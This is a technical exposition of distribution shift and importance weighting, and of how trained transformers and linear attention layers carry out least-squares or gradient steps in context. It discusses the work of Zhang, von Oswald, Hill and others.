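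The training data may give little warning of the coming failure. Buja and colleagues point out that a model looks better specified over a narrow range of inputs, and in our example the best line's error over an interval of width $h$ is $h^4/180$. Add noise of variance 0.25 to the outputs. A sample of 50 points from $[0,1]$ then shows a curvature only about one standard error away from zero, which most analysts would dismiss. On new data from the same interval, the line's squared error, noise included, is 0.256, almost all of it noise. On $[1,2]$ it is 1.59. (The factor of 241 is thus a feature of noise-free data; here the factor is about 6.)

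Only some of these shifts hurt a model that fits a new line to each context. If its examples and its question both move to $[1,2]$, it finds the second line and its error stays at $1/180$. It fails when the question lies in $[1,2]$ but the examples stay in $[0,1]$, and the extra error is then an objective gap.

### Reweighting the training data

Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ be the density of the inputs in training and $p_{\text{te}}$ their density in use. Under covariate shift, we can rewrite the expected loss on the test inputs as an average over the training distribution:

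$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[\ell(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}.$$

The identity holds because the conditional density of $y$ given $x$ is the same on both sides and cancels. So we can fit the model without test outputs by weighting each training point by $w(x)$, a method called importance weighting. Hidetoshi Shimodaira, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), showed that for a misspecified model these weights are the best choice in large samples, where they recover the best approximation for the test inputs. Equal weights are best if the model is correctly specified. In samples of moderate size, weights between $w(x)$ and equal weights may do better, and he selected them using an estimate of the expected loss.

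Weighting cannot fix the first example. The intervals $[0,1]$ and $[1,2]$ share only a single point, so no training point resembles the test inputs, and the ratio is infinite at those inputs. Feng and Tian (2024) call this case "not fixable in general" in their lecture slides, *Covariate Shift*.

Suppose instead that 90% of training inputs fall in $[0,1]$ and 10% in $[1,2]$, uniformly within each, and that the test inputs have these shares reversed. The weights are $1/9$ on the first interval and 9 on the second. In a sample of 100, each of the ten or so points in $[1,2]$ counts 81 times as much as a point in $[0,1]$, so the noise in those few points largely determines the fitted line.

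A common compromise is to raise the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive the large-sample distribution of the resulting estimate, which makes the trade-off easy to calculate. The table applies this result to the parabola with noise of variance 2, where error is the squared distance from the true curve on test inputs. The finite-sample figures are approximations that keep only terms of order $1/n$.

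| Power $\lambda$ | Line in the limit | Error, $n=100$ | Error, $n=1{,}000$ | Error, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $1.62x-0.44$ | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| ½ | $2x-0.67$ | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 1 (full weights) | $2.38x-1.21$ | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Full weighting works best with 1,000 points, but half-strength weighting works better with 100. The best power depends on the noise, the shift and the degree of misspecification, none of which the analyst usually knows. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the fits for many powers, using a criterion that needs only training data and unlabelled test inputs. They prove that when the model is misspecified, the average is asymptotically as good as the best possible mixture of those fits. When the model is correctly specified, the average settles near the unweighted fit, but this result requires a penalty that grows with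 the sample size. The penalty that makes the criterion unbiased does not meet this requirement. The theory also assumes that the density ratio is bounded above and estimated with little error.

The density ratio is rarely known, so it usually has to be estimated. *Robust Covariate Shift Adaptation for Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, 2023) shows that the estimation error can bias the fitted parameters and slow their convergence, even if the estimated ratio converges to the true one. Kato's remedy adds a second estimate, a flexible prediction of the output from the input, and is consistent if either estimate is consistent.

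Recent work addresses the instability in other ways. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the weights from a representation of the inputs. Each new ratio is the average of the original ratios over all training inputs with the same representation, which evens out extreme weights. If the representation is fixed and meets a sufficiency condition on the training distribution, and a further condition holds, the expected test error is strictly lower in large enough samples, even when the predictor class is misspecified. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) aims to drop the assumption that the ratio has an upper bound.

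*Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) avoids modelling the ratio. It matches each test input to its nearest training input and weights each training point by its number of matches. This still assumes that the test inputs lie within the range that training covers. With our two separate intervals, all the weight would fall on the training point closest to 1, which is not enough to determine a line.

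### When the class contains the truth

For a well-specified model, the true parameter gives the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore in any average over inputs. Feng and Tian explain that this is why no weights are needed. The training inputs affect only how precisely we can estimate the parameter from a finite sample.

Ge and colleagues make this quantitative for parametric models, those with a fixed number of parameters. With $n$ training points, the excess test loss of plain maximum likelihood is at most of order

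$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(I_{\text{te}}\,I_{\text{tr}}^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

up to a logarithmic factor. The matrices are the Fisher information on the two input distributions, which measures how sharply the expected loss curves around the true parameter. $I_{\text{tr}}^{-1}$ describes how uncertain the estimated parameter is, and $I_{\text{te}}$ how much such an error costs on the test inputs. A lower bound of the same order gives the optimality result mentioned earlier, and neither bound requires the density ratio to be bounded.

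The penalty can be mild, as their linear example shows. The training inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions, and the test inputs have the same spread but a mean at distance $a$ from the origin, so the trace is $a^2+d$. In ten dimensions, a shift of length 10 raises the trace from 10 to 110, so reaching the same accuracy takes about eleven times as much data as it would without the shift. But for the misspecified line, no amount of data from $[0,1]$ brings the error on $[1,2]$ below 1.34.

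Ge and colleagues show that when the model class is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong member of the class, while the weighted version converges to the right one. They bound the weighted version's error, this time assuming a bounded density ratio, and prove that the bound is minimax optimal in some cases, meaning that no other method has a better worst case, up to constants. This optimality result is much narrower than the one for well-specified models because it covers only input distributions and model classes that they chose for the purpose. If the model is well specified, weighting tends to waste data.

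The distinction between well-specified and misspecified models also applies to nonparametric models, whose flexibility can grow with the data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a penalized least-squares function from a space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Even an infinite-dimensional space can exclude the true function, as a space of smooth functions does when the true function has a jump. The fit then converges to the best approximation within the space, and the weights determine which distribution "best" refers to. Equal weights give the best approximation for the training inputs, while density-ratio weights give the best one for the test inputs. If the space contains the true function, both fits converge to it. The paper also finds that a well-chosen cap on the largest weights can speed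 up convergence.

### Would a richer model remove the problem?

Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, which would make their favourable result the relevant one. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* likewise interprets the reported robustness of over-parameterized models, which have more parameters than the data require, as a sign that added capacity brings a model closer to the well-specified case. The argument is sound when the added capacity makes the model class contain the true function. In the parabola example, replacing lines with quadratics does this, and the error on $[1,2]$ then tends to zero as data from $[0,1]$ accumulate.

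But the richer class needs enough data to predict well on the new interval. For a quadratic fitted on $[0,1]$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is about $3\sigma^2/n$ on the old interval and $255\sigma^2/n$ on the new one. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the line predicts better than the quadratic on $[1,2]$ unless the sample has more than about 45 points, even though the line belongs to the wrong class.

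The training data must also determine the parameters that matter later. Add one more term to the quadratics:

$$y=a+bx+cx^2+k\max(0,\,x-1).$$

This class still contains the truth, at $k=0$. On $[0,1]$ the new term is zero, so every value of $k$ fits the training data equally well, and the error on $[1,2]$ can be $k^2/3$ for any $k$ at all. The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not apply, because the training Fisher information has no inverse. Here the result depends on whatever makes the training algorithm prefer one value of $k$ to another. A large network has very many such undetermined directions, so a claim that it extrapolates correctly is a claim about those preferences as well as about its capacity. (A learned prior over tasks can also be misspecified, however expressive the network.)

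Weighting doesn't help much either when a model has enough capacity to fit every training output exactly. Any such fit has zero weighted loss whatever the weights, so the weights no longer favour one exact fit over another. This agrees with an experiment by Byrd and Lipton, in which weighting affected a deep classifier early in training but had less and less effect once the network had separated the classes.

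Finally, all of these results assume that the relation between input and output stays the same. If the true relation changes to $y=x^2+1$ after training, a model that has learned $x^2$ perfectly has an error of 1 on every input. The weighting identity also fails, because the conditional densities no longer cancel. Unlabelled test inputs cannot reveal the change, so correcting for it requires some outputs from the new distribution or outside knowledge of how the relation has changed.

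## A single attention layer trained to solve regression problems

Training a transformer on many small regression problems penalizes wrong predictions, but doesn't specify an objective for fitting each problem or a method of minimizing it. We know exactly what one simplified attention layer learns from this training. It takes a single gradient step on the least-squares objective of its prompt, rescaled by a matrix fixed in its weights. That matrix suits the training inputs, which largely determines the distribution shifts the layer can handle.

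### The training problem

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) introduced the set-up in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* Each prompt is a small data set followed by a query,

$$(x_1,y_1,\;x_2,y_2,\;\dots,\;x_N,y_N,\;x_q),$$

where $y_i=h(x_i)$ for a hidden function $h$ drawn afresh for every prompt. The model has to predict $h(x_q)$, and the outer loss is its squared error on that query. When the functions were linear, the trained transformers' predictions closely resembled those of ordinary least squares. Transformers trained on small neural networks or decision trees learned those from prompts too.

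Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed the linear case mathematically. The inputs have $d$ dimensions and come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Each prompt has its own weight vector $w$, drawn from a normal distribution with covariance $I$, and the outputs are $y_i=w^\top x_i$ without noise. The outer loss is

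$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(\hat y-w^\top x_q)^2\big].$$

Without noise, $d$ examples are enough to determine $w$, and least squares recovers it exactly. For prompts with at least $d$ examples, the objective gap is therefore zero, and any error the trained model makes is due to the solver gap.

### How attention computes a gradient step

An attention layer adds to each token a weighted sum of values computed from all the tokens. The weights come from scores that compare the tokens in pairs, and a function called the softmax normally makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax. Arrange the prompt as a matrix with one column per example and a zero in place of the missing answer:

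$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_N&x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer outputs

$$Z+\frac1N\,W^{PV}Z\,\big(Z^\top W^{KQ}Z\big),$$

and its prediction is the bottom-right entry, where the zero was.

Suppose that $W^{PV}$ keeps only the bottom row, so that the value of example $i$ is its output $y_i$. Suppose also that $W^{KQ}$ compares only the input parts of the tokens, through a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $A$. The score between example $i$ and the query is then $x_i^\top A x_q$, and the prediction is

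$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_q.$$

The query's own column adds nothing because its output entry is zero.

Now take the least-squares objective for the same prompt,

$$L(\phi)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i-\phi^\top x_i)^2.$$

Its gradient at $\phi=0$ is $-\frac1N\sum_i y_ix_i$. A step of size $\eta$ from zero gives $\phi_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$, and the prediction $\phi_1^\top x_q$ equals the layer's output when $A=\eta I$. Groups led by Johannes von Oswald and Ekin Akyürek had already constructed transformer weights that carry out such a step. They had also observed that trained transformers make similar predictions when the inputs vary equally in all directions, but had not proved that training finds these weights.

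### What training finds

Zhang and colleagues prove this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over all possible prompts. The loss is not convex, because the prediction multiplies entries of $W^{PV}$ by entries of $W^{KQ}$. Even so, from a suitable small random initialization, gradient flow reaches a global minimum. On a new prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer predicts

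$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\,I.$$

The length $N$ in $\Gamma$ is that of the training prompts, whatever the length of the new one. (The proof requires an initialization that keeps the two weight matrices balanced throughout training, and leaves other initializations open.)

A short calculation explains the matrix. Let $S=\frac1N\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ be the covariance of the inputs in one training prompt. The average of $y_ix_i$ is then $Sw$, so the layer predicts $x_q^\top ASw$ where the right answer is $x_q^\top w$. Averaging the squared error over tasks and queries gives

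$$\mathbb E\operatorname{tr}\big[\Lambda\,(AS-I)(AS-I)^\top\big],$$

which is smallest when $A\,\mathbb E[S^2]=\mathbb E[S]$. For normal inputs, $\mathbb E[S]=\Lambda$ and $\mathbb E[S^2]=\Gamma\Lambda$, so $A=\Gamma^{-1}$.

If $\Lambda=I$, the layer takes an ordinary gradient step of size $N/(N+d+1)$. The step size is less than 1 because the covariance of a short prompt fluctuates around $I$, and a full step would overshoot too often. The table applies the formula to 20-dimensional inputs and lists errors as multiples of the error from always predicting zero.

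| Training length $N$ | Step size | Error with $N$ examples | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Exact least squares would make no error in any of these cases. A longer prompt helps the layer only up to a point, because the step size stays fixed at the value that suited the training length. Zhang and colleagues show that the layer's error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at most order $1/M+1/N^2$, ignoring factors that depend on the dimension and the covariance. Shorter prompts can do more harm. A layer trained with 40 examples and given only 10 has an error of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting zero.

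### A preconditioner stored in the weights

A plain gradient step does badly when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the prompt is long and the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and ¼ in the other. The average of $y_ix_i$ is close to $\Lambda w=(4w_1,\;w_2/4)$. A step of size ¼ gets the first weight right but brings the second to only a sixteenth of its true value. A step large enough for the second weight would make the first 16 times too large.

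Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix that corrects such imbalances. Multiplying by $\Lambda^{-1}$ gets both weights right in one step. The trained layer does nearly the same, because $\Gamma$ approaches $\Lambda$ as the training prompts get longer. Ahn and colleagues also showed, in the concurrent *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning* (2023), that such layers have global minima with small error on inputs of unequal variance.

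Newton's method also preconditions the gradient, but with the inverse of $S$, the covariance of the prompt's own inputs. For least squares, it reaches the exact minimum in one step whenever $S$ is invertible, however the inputs are distributed. The attention layer instead uses the same $\Gamma^{-1}$ for every prompt. With a single training covariance, this adds little error on long prompts because $S$ is always close to $\Lambda$.

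The layer also could not compute the inverse even if it needed to. If every input in a prompt is multiplied by $c$ and the task $w$ stays the same, the outputs and the correct answer also grow by a factor of $c$. But the layer's prediction grows by a factor of $c^3$, because it is a sum of products of three token entries. So whatever its weights, a layer that predicts correctly on the original prompt is wrong by a factor of $c^2$ on the scaled one.

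### Which shifts the layer tolerates

A task shift changes how the outputs depend on the inputs, while the inputs keep their training distribution. The new tasks may have larger weights, noisy outputs or even a nonlinear relation. The stored matrix still matches the inputs, so for long training and test prompts the prediction approaches

$$x_q^\top\Lambda^{-1}\,\mathbb E[yx],$$

which is the best linear predictor for the new task. Noise that is independent of the inputs and has mean zero averages out of this expression. If the new relation is a curve, the layer finds approximately the straight line that fits it best, as a statistician with a misspecified linear model would. (The layer has no intercept, so the line passes through the origin.)

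A query shift gives the query a different distribution from the example inputs. The layer still predicts correctly if the relation is linear, the example inputs keep their training covariance, and prompts are long enough in both training and use, because it has then recovered $w$, which gives the right answer for any query. With a short prompt, the query may point in a direction that no example covers. If $\Lambda=I$ and the query is orthogonal to every example input, the prediction is zero, and Garg and colleagues observed the same behaviour in full transformers. The layer can also fail under a query shift if the relation is nonlinear, as with the line fitted to a parabola.

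Covariate shift here means that the inputs of the new prompts, examples included, have a different distribution from those in training. Least squares with noise-free linear data is unaffected. The layer is not, because its stored matrix no longer cancels the covariance of the prompt:

$$\hat y\approx x_q^\top\Lambda^{-1}\Lambda_{\text{new}}\,w.$$

Take a layer trained on long prompts with covariance $I$ and test it on long prompts with covariance $4I$, which amounts to doubling every input. The formula gives

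$$\hat y\approx4\,x_q^\top w,\qquad(\hat y-x_q^\top w)^2\approx9\,(x_q^\top w)^2.$$

The predictions are four times too large, and the squared error is nine times that of always predicting zero. The inner objective also ends at nine times its starting value. As in the earlier example with doubled inputs, the fixed step overshoots the minimum so far that taking no step would have been better. This happens for this layer whenever the variance of the inputs more than doubles.

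The layer fails on the shifted prompt only because it does not reach the minimum of the least-squares objective. That minimum is still at the true $w$, so richer features or a different inner objective would not help.

### Two attempted repairs

Varying the covariance during training does not fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues analysed training in which each prompt draws a new variance for each input direction, independently, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Gradient flow again reaches a global minimum, but for long prompts the stored matrix becomes $I/3$. In a direction with variance $\lambda$, the layer then estimates the weight as $\lambda/3$ times its true value, which is right only when $\lambda=3$, and its predictions average a third of the correct value.

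Varied training does reduce the error on such prompts. Compared with always predicting zero, a layer trained only on covariance $I$ has three times the error, and a layer trained on varied prompts has one third of the error. But no fixed matrix can do better than one third, whereas least squares has no error.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, also studied changing the layer while it is in use, by adjusting the attention temperature, a number $\tau$ that divides the scores before the softmax. To make the analysis tractable, they used an approximation to softmax attention that still normalizes the attention weights. Because of this normalization, a shift in the mean of the inputs does no harm, whereas linear attention is sensitive to such a shift. A change in covariance degrades both.

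For a model trained on covariance $I$ and tested on $aI$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and task weights of variance $b$, their best temperature is approximately

$$\tau=a+\frac1l\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+ad\Big),$$

where $l$ is the length of the prompt. For long prompts it tends to $a$. In the example with covariance $4I$ the temperature should therefore be 4, which divides the predictions by four and makes them right. Short or noisy prompts call for a higher temperature, and hence for a smaller step, much as early stopping does. In simulations with 50-dimensional inputs, the adjusted temperature brought the model back close to the best possible error after a covariance shift.

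A single temperature cannot undo a change that differs between directions. If one variance rises to 4 and another falls to ¼, the first estimate has to shrink and the second has to grow. Using the formula also requires knowing the shift, so Demir and Doğan propose estimating the temperature from the attention scores, as the ratio of the scores' variance to their mean. This ratio supplies information about the prompt's inputs that the fixed matrix lacks.

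They tested this rule on Llama2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model, by putting wrong but related answers into the example science questions. Adjusting the temperature raised the share of exactly correct answers across several prompt lengths and noise levels, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers in the examples. This agrees with the noise term in their formula. The experiment did not test the covariance term, because it changed the answers but not the distribution of the questions.

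### Larger transformers under shift

The scaling argument against a single layer does not apply to a transformer with many layers, which can use early layers to measure the prompt's inputs and later layers to correct for them. Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 20-dimensional problems with prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. Models trained on covariance $I$ still worked on randomly varied covariances of the same average size, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied covariances improved results on these larger inputs, but the models still did not match least squares at nine times the variance.

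All these models also made much larger errors when a prompt was longer than those in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place, because training never adjusts the encodings for positions it doesn't include.

*Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) reports a harder test. The paper trained 12-layer transformers on noise-free problems with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, with inputs confined to a random 10-dimensional subspace. It then tested them on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space. Least squares works on all three, given enough examples. The transformer did well only on inputs from the training subspace, and its error grew steadily as the inputs moved into the orthogonal one. Its errors also differed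 from those of a baseline that ran least squares on only the part of each input within the training subspace, so the transformer was not doing that either.

Confining the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave nearly identical results. The inputs still covered all 20 dimensions, so this was purely a task shift. The larger model therefore failed on a kind of change that Zhang and colleagues say their layer tolerates easily.

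Hill and colleagues also tested inputs at 0.5 to 10 times the training scale. The error of least squares stayed nearly constant, while that of a transformer trained at one scale grew rapidly. Training on scales 1, 2 and 3 together substantially reduced this increase.

The researchers found that the network's internal representations could help identify unfamiliar prompts. For prompts like those in training, the representations just before the output varied mainly along the same two directions. The researchers used these directions to define a region designed to contain 95% of familiar prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of those from the orthogonal subspace.

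### How precise is the learned solver?

Even on prompts like those in training, Hill and colleagues found that least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer once there were more examples than dimensions. Training two or three times as long made no appreciable difference. The gap is less serious than it sounds, because the data have no noise and exact least squares therefore makes only rounding errors. Any approximate method will trail it by orders of magnitude, as ridge regression did in their comparison.

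Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*. They trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 5 unknowns and 20 noise-free equations. If each layer performed another step of an iterative method, the error should have kept falling with depth. The transformers' error fell faster than gradient descent's at first, but then stalled at a mean squared error of about $10^{-8}$, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller, near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

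They trace part of the problem to multiplication, which every gradient step requires. They prove that one layer of softmax attention cannot square a number exactly for all inputs. In their experiments, an 8-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers reached an error of about $10^{-6}$. Linear attention can express the products exactly, but standard training still does not find weights that compute them precisely.

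Their test with larger outputs is harder to reconcile with a least-squares solver. They kept the input distribution fixed and made the task weights, and therefore the outputs, ten times larger. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$. For least squares, ridge regression or any fixed number of gradient steps from zero, the prediction is proportional to the outputs, so the squared error would rise by a factor of only 100. The one-layer model also has this property. The 12-layer transformer therefore cannot be running any of these methods with fixed settings over that whole range of output scales.

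### Do the failures refute the least-squares account?

The failures refute the version of the account in which a trained transformer solves whatever least-squares problem it receives. Zhang and colleagues' theorem had already refuted this version for one layer, even on the training distribution. In a weaker version, the network approximates steps on the prompt's least-squares objective, using constants fitted to the training data. Failure on other data is not by itself evidence against this version, because such a network would be expected to fail there.

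The two subspace experiments show this well because we can work out what the single layer would do in each. If the training inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, the training loss does not depend on how the stored matrix acts on the other 10 dimensions. Gradient flow leaves that part of the matrix at its initial value, so the layer's predictions in those dimensions are arbitrary.

If the weight vectors lie in the subspace instead, and the inputs have covariance $I$, repeating the earlier minimization gives

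$$A=\frac{1}{1+\frac{11}{N}}\,P,$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the subspace. This matrix removes everything outside it. For a new task in the orthogonal subspace and a long prompt, the layer predicts nearly zero, whatever the examples show. So a model that takes exactly one preconditioned gradient step would fail both tests of Hill and colleagues. The tolerance to task shift that Zhang and colleagues prove also depends on training tasks that point in every direction.

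The outer loss rewards ignoring the unused directions, even though doing so departs from least squares. When all training tasks lie in a known 10-dimensional subspace, 10 examples are enough to identify a task, whereas plain least squares needs 20. Hill and colleagues found that the transformer's error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the training subspace, as expected of a predictor that exploits the restriction.

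*Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty* (Cao, Trinh et al., 2026) provides more evidence of such departures. When the true weights were all positive, drawn from an exponential distribution, the transformers had lower error than least squares and ridge regression for prompts of up to about 30 examples. When the weights were spread evenly over a sphere, leaving no preferred direction to exploit, the methods performed alike. When the noise was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, more examples helped the transformer, which had been trained on absolute instead of squared error, but did not help least squares or ridge regression.

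Cao and colleagues interpret their results as robust adaptation to unknown distributions. However, they trained and tested each model on the same input distribution, so their results do not conflict with the failures under covariate shift that Hill and colleagues report.

Liu and colleagues also trained a three-layer linear attention model explicitly to output the gradient of a least-squares problem. Its error was about $10^{-13}$ on problems like those in training. When they applied it repeatedly to problems outside that distribution, it did almost as badly as the ordinary transformer, and its iterates eventually diverged. This model failed under shift even though it had learned to compute gradients almost exactly on its training distribution, so a similar failure in an ordinary transformer does not rule out that it approximates gradient steps on prompts like those in its training.

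Good performance on familiar prompts does not establish a transformer's inner objective. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict both an output and its uncertainty. The models came close to the best possible predictor on the training distribution, but did not necessarily behave like it when the tasks changed. The formula for a single attention layer's weights shows which algorithm the layer runs, but a deep transformer's error curve can closely match that of least squares without establishing its inner objective. Identifying that objective requires examining the network's internal computation or testing it on prompts where the candidate algorithms give different predictions.

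## A sequence predictor that fits a linear model to its context

The transformers in the last section were trained on prompts that already contained input-output pairs. Ordinary text has no such pairs, and language models are trained only to predict the next token. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this training alone led small transformers to fit something like least squares on synthetic sequences, but the network first had to assemble the input-output pairs itself. The way it assembles them suits the training sequences but causes an objective gap on other data.

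### From a sequence to a least-squares problem

In the basic task, every sequence follows a linear rule,

$$s_{t+1}=W s_t+\text{noise},$$

where $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths unchanged). Each sequence has its own $W$, so a good predictor must estimate $W$ from the observations so far. The inner objective is the one given at the start:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

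A layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on this objective if each token holds both halves of a pair. von Oswald and colleagues construct such a layer for tokens with three parts, $(\Phi_0s_t,\;s_t,\;s_{t-1})$, where $\Phi_0$ is an initial guess at $W$. The weights make the layer compare the current observation $s_t$ with the earlier input $s_{t'-1}$ in each token. The value it then adds is proportional to $s_{t'}-\Phi_0s_{t'-1}$, the error of the initial guess on that pair. Summed over the context, the update to the first part of the token is

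$$\eta\sum_{t'=2}^{t}\big(s_{t'}-\Phi_0s_{t'-1}\big)\,\big(s_{t'-1}^\top s_t\big)=-\eta\,\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\,s_t.$$

The first part started as $\Phi_0s_t$, so it now holds the prediction of a linear model that has taken one gradient step from $\Phi_0$. The layer does this at every position in parallel, and each position has its own objective $L_t$.

An ordinary input token contains only $s_t$. If a transformer uses this method, its early layers must copy the previous observation into the current token. This copying, called token binding, determines which pairs enter the inner objective.

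### Token binding in trained networks

von Oswald and colleagues looked for binding with probes, which are simple linear decoders trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. In a seven-layer transformer, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 could recover observation 49 almost perfectly, but not earlier ones. The first layer's attention also fell almost entirely on the current and previous tokens, whatever the data.

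The number of observations the network bound together changed with the task. In one variant, the network received only 5 numbers computed from a hidden state of 15 numbers. A single observation then doesn't determine the next one, but without noise, a stack of $k$ successive observations does if $5k\ge15$. Least squares on stacks of at least three observations therefore solves the problem. In the networks trained on this variant, probes could recover the current observation and the four before it.

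In another variant, the hidden state passed through a fixed nonlinear function before being multiplied by $W$. Least squares still works if it uses the function's outputs as its inputs. Early layers of the trained networks developed features from which a probe could read those outputs, and binding followed. The classification section describes richer features as a remedy, and here the networks learned them because the training data required them.

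### From one gradient step to many layers

The clearest evidence about the fit itself comes from networks with one layer of linear attention and tokens that are already bound. After training, their weights had the block pattern of the construction, and their test loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and initial guess. The agreement held when the experimenters used matrices that shrink the state instead of rotating it.

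Deeper linear networks also learned highly regular weights. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block of weights in a trained six-layer network with a multiple of the identity matrix, reducing the numbers per attention head in each layer from 3,200 to 16. The compressed network reached nearly the same loss. A network with weights halfway between the compressed and trained ones did too, which suggests that the discarded 99.5% had little effect.

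The compressed formula is hard to read as an algorithm, though, so the evidence about deeper networks is less direct. The proposed algorithm starts from the exact solution of the regularized problem, whose prediction is

$$\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)\,H_t\,s_t,\qquad H_t=\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $1/\lambda$ is the strength of a ridge penalty. Apart from $H_t$, this is the prediction after one gradient step from zero. A network can therefore spend its early layers turning $s_t$ into $H_ts_t$ and take a single gradient step at the end. It does not have to invert a matrix, because the repeated update

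$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,\big(s_t-H_t^{-1}v\big)$$

converges to $H_ts_t$ for small enough $\alpha$, and one layer of linear attention can compute each update. Unlike the fixed preconditioner of a single regression-trained layer, $H_t$ comes from the context itself.

Probes supported this account, decoding both the next observation and the preconditioned input $H_ts_t$ more accurately in deeper layers and with longer contexts. Probes show only that these quantities are available, not that later layers use them. The networks' error curves add some support, since three- and seven-layer softmax transformers improved with context length almost exactly as three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm did. The experimenters had tuned the algorithm's constants for accuracy, not to resemble the network.

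The constants also limit the learned solver. The update above converges only if $\alpha$ times the largest eigenvalue of $H_t^{-1}$ is below 2, so inputs much larger than those in training can make it diverge, just as they make a single fixed step overshoot.

Even the exact minimizer is not quite the best predictor for the training sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues describe regularized least squares as inference with the correct prior, but the ridge penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the entries of $W$, and their main experiments draw orthogonal matrices. In ten dimensions, an orthogonal matrix has 45 free parameters and a general one has 100. A predictor that used orthogonality could learn $W$ from less data, so some objective gap exists even without a distribution shift. But no standard transformer in their comparison beat a network with a built-in exact least-squares layer, so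 there is little sign that the transformers learned to use orthogonality.

### When training provably finds the gradient step

The experiments don't show whether training must lead to this solution. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) answers this question for one layer of linear attention with tokens that are already bound. The sequences have no noise and follow $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, where $W$ is diagonal and its entries $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are random complex numbers of absolute value 1. Each coordinate therefore rotates at its own speed and keeps its initial size. The only remaining choice is the distribution of the starting vector $x_1$.

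They prove that gradient flow finds one step of plain gradient descent under a condition on the moments of $x_1$. Take any product of powers of up to four different coordinates in which at least one coordinate appears to the first power. The average of every such product must be zero. The quantities

$$\kappa_1=\mathbb E[x_{1j}^4],\qquad \kappa_2=\mathbb E[x_{1j}^6],\qquad \kappa_3=\sum_{r\ne j}\mathbb E[x_{1j}^2x_{1r}^4]$$

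must also be finite and the same for every coordinate $j$. Independent, identically distributed coordinates with mean zero and finite moments satisfy the condition. It ensures that the gradient never pushes the weights away from the diagonal pattern of the construction. (The proof also assumes that the weights start in this pattern. In simulations with ordinary random initial weights, the pattern emerged anyway and the test results were the same.)

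At position $t$ the trained layer takes a step of size $c/(t-1)$ from zero, with

$$c=\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_2+h\,\kappa_3},\qquad h=\frac{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{T-2}}{T-2}.$$

The term $h\,\kappa_3$ reflects interference between coordinates and vanishes as the length $T$ of the training sequences grows.

### The right objective, poorly minimized

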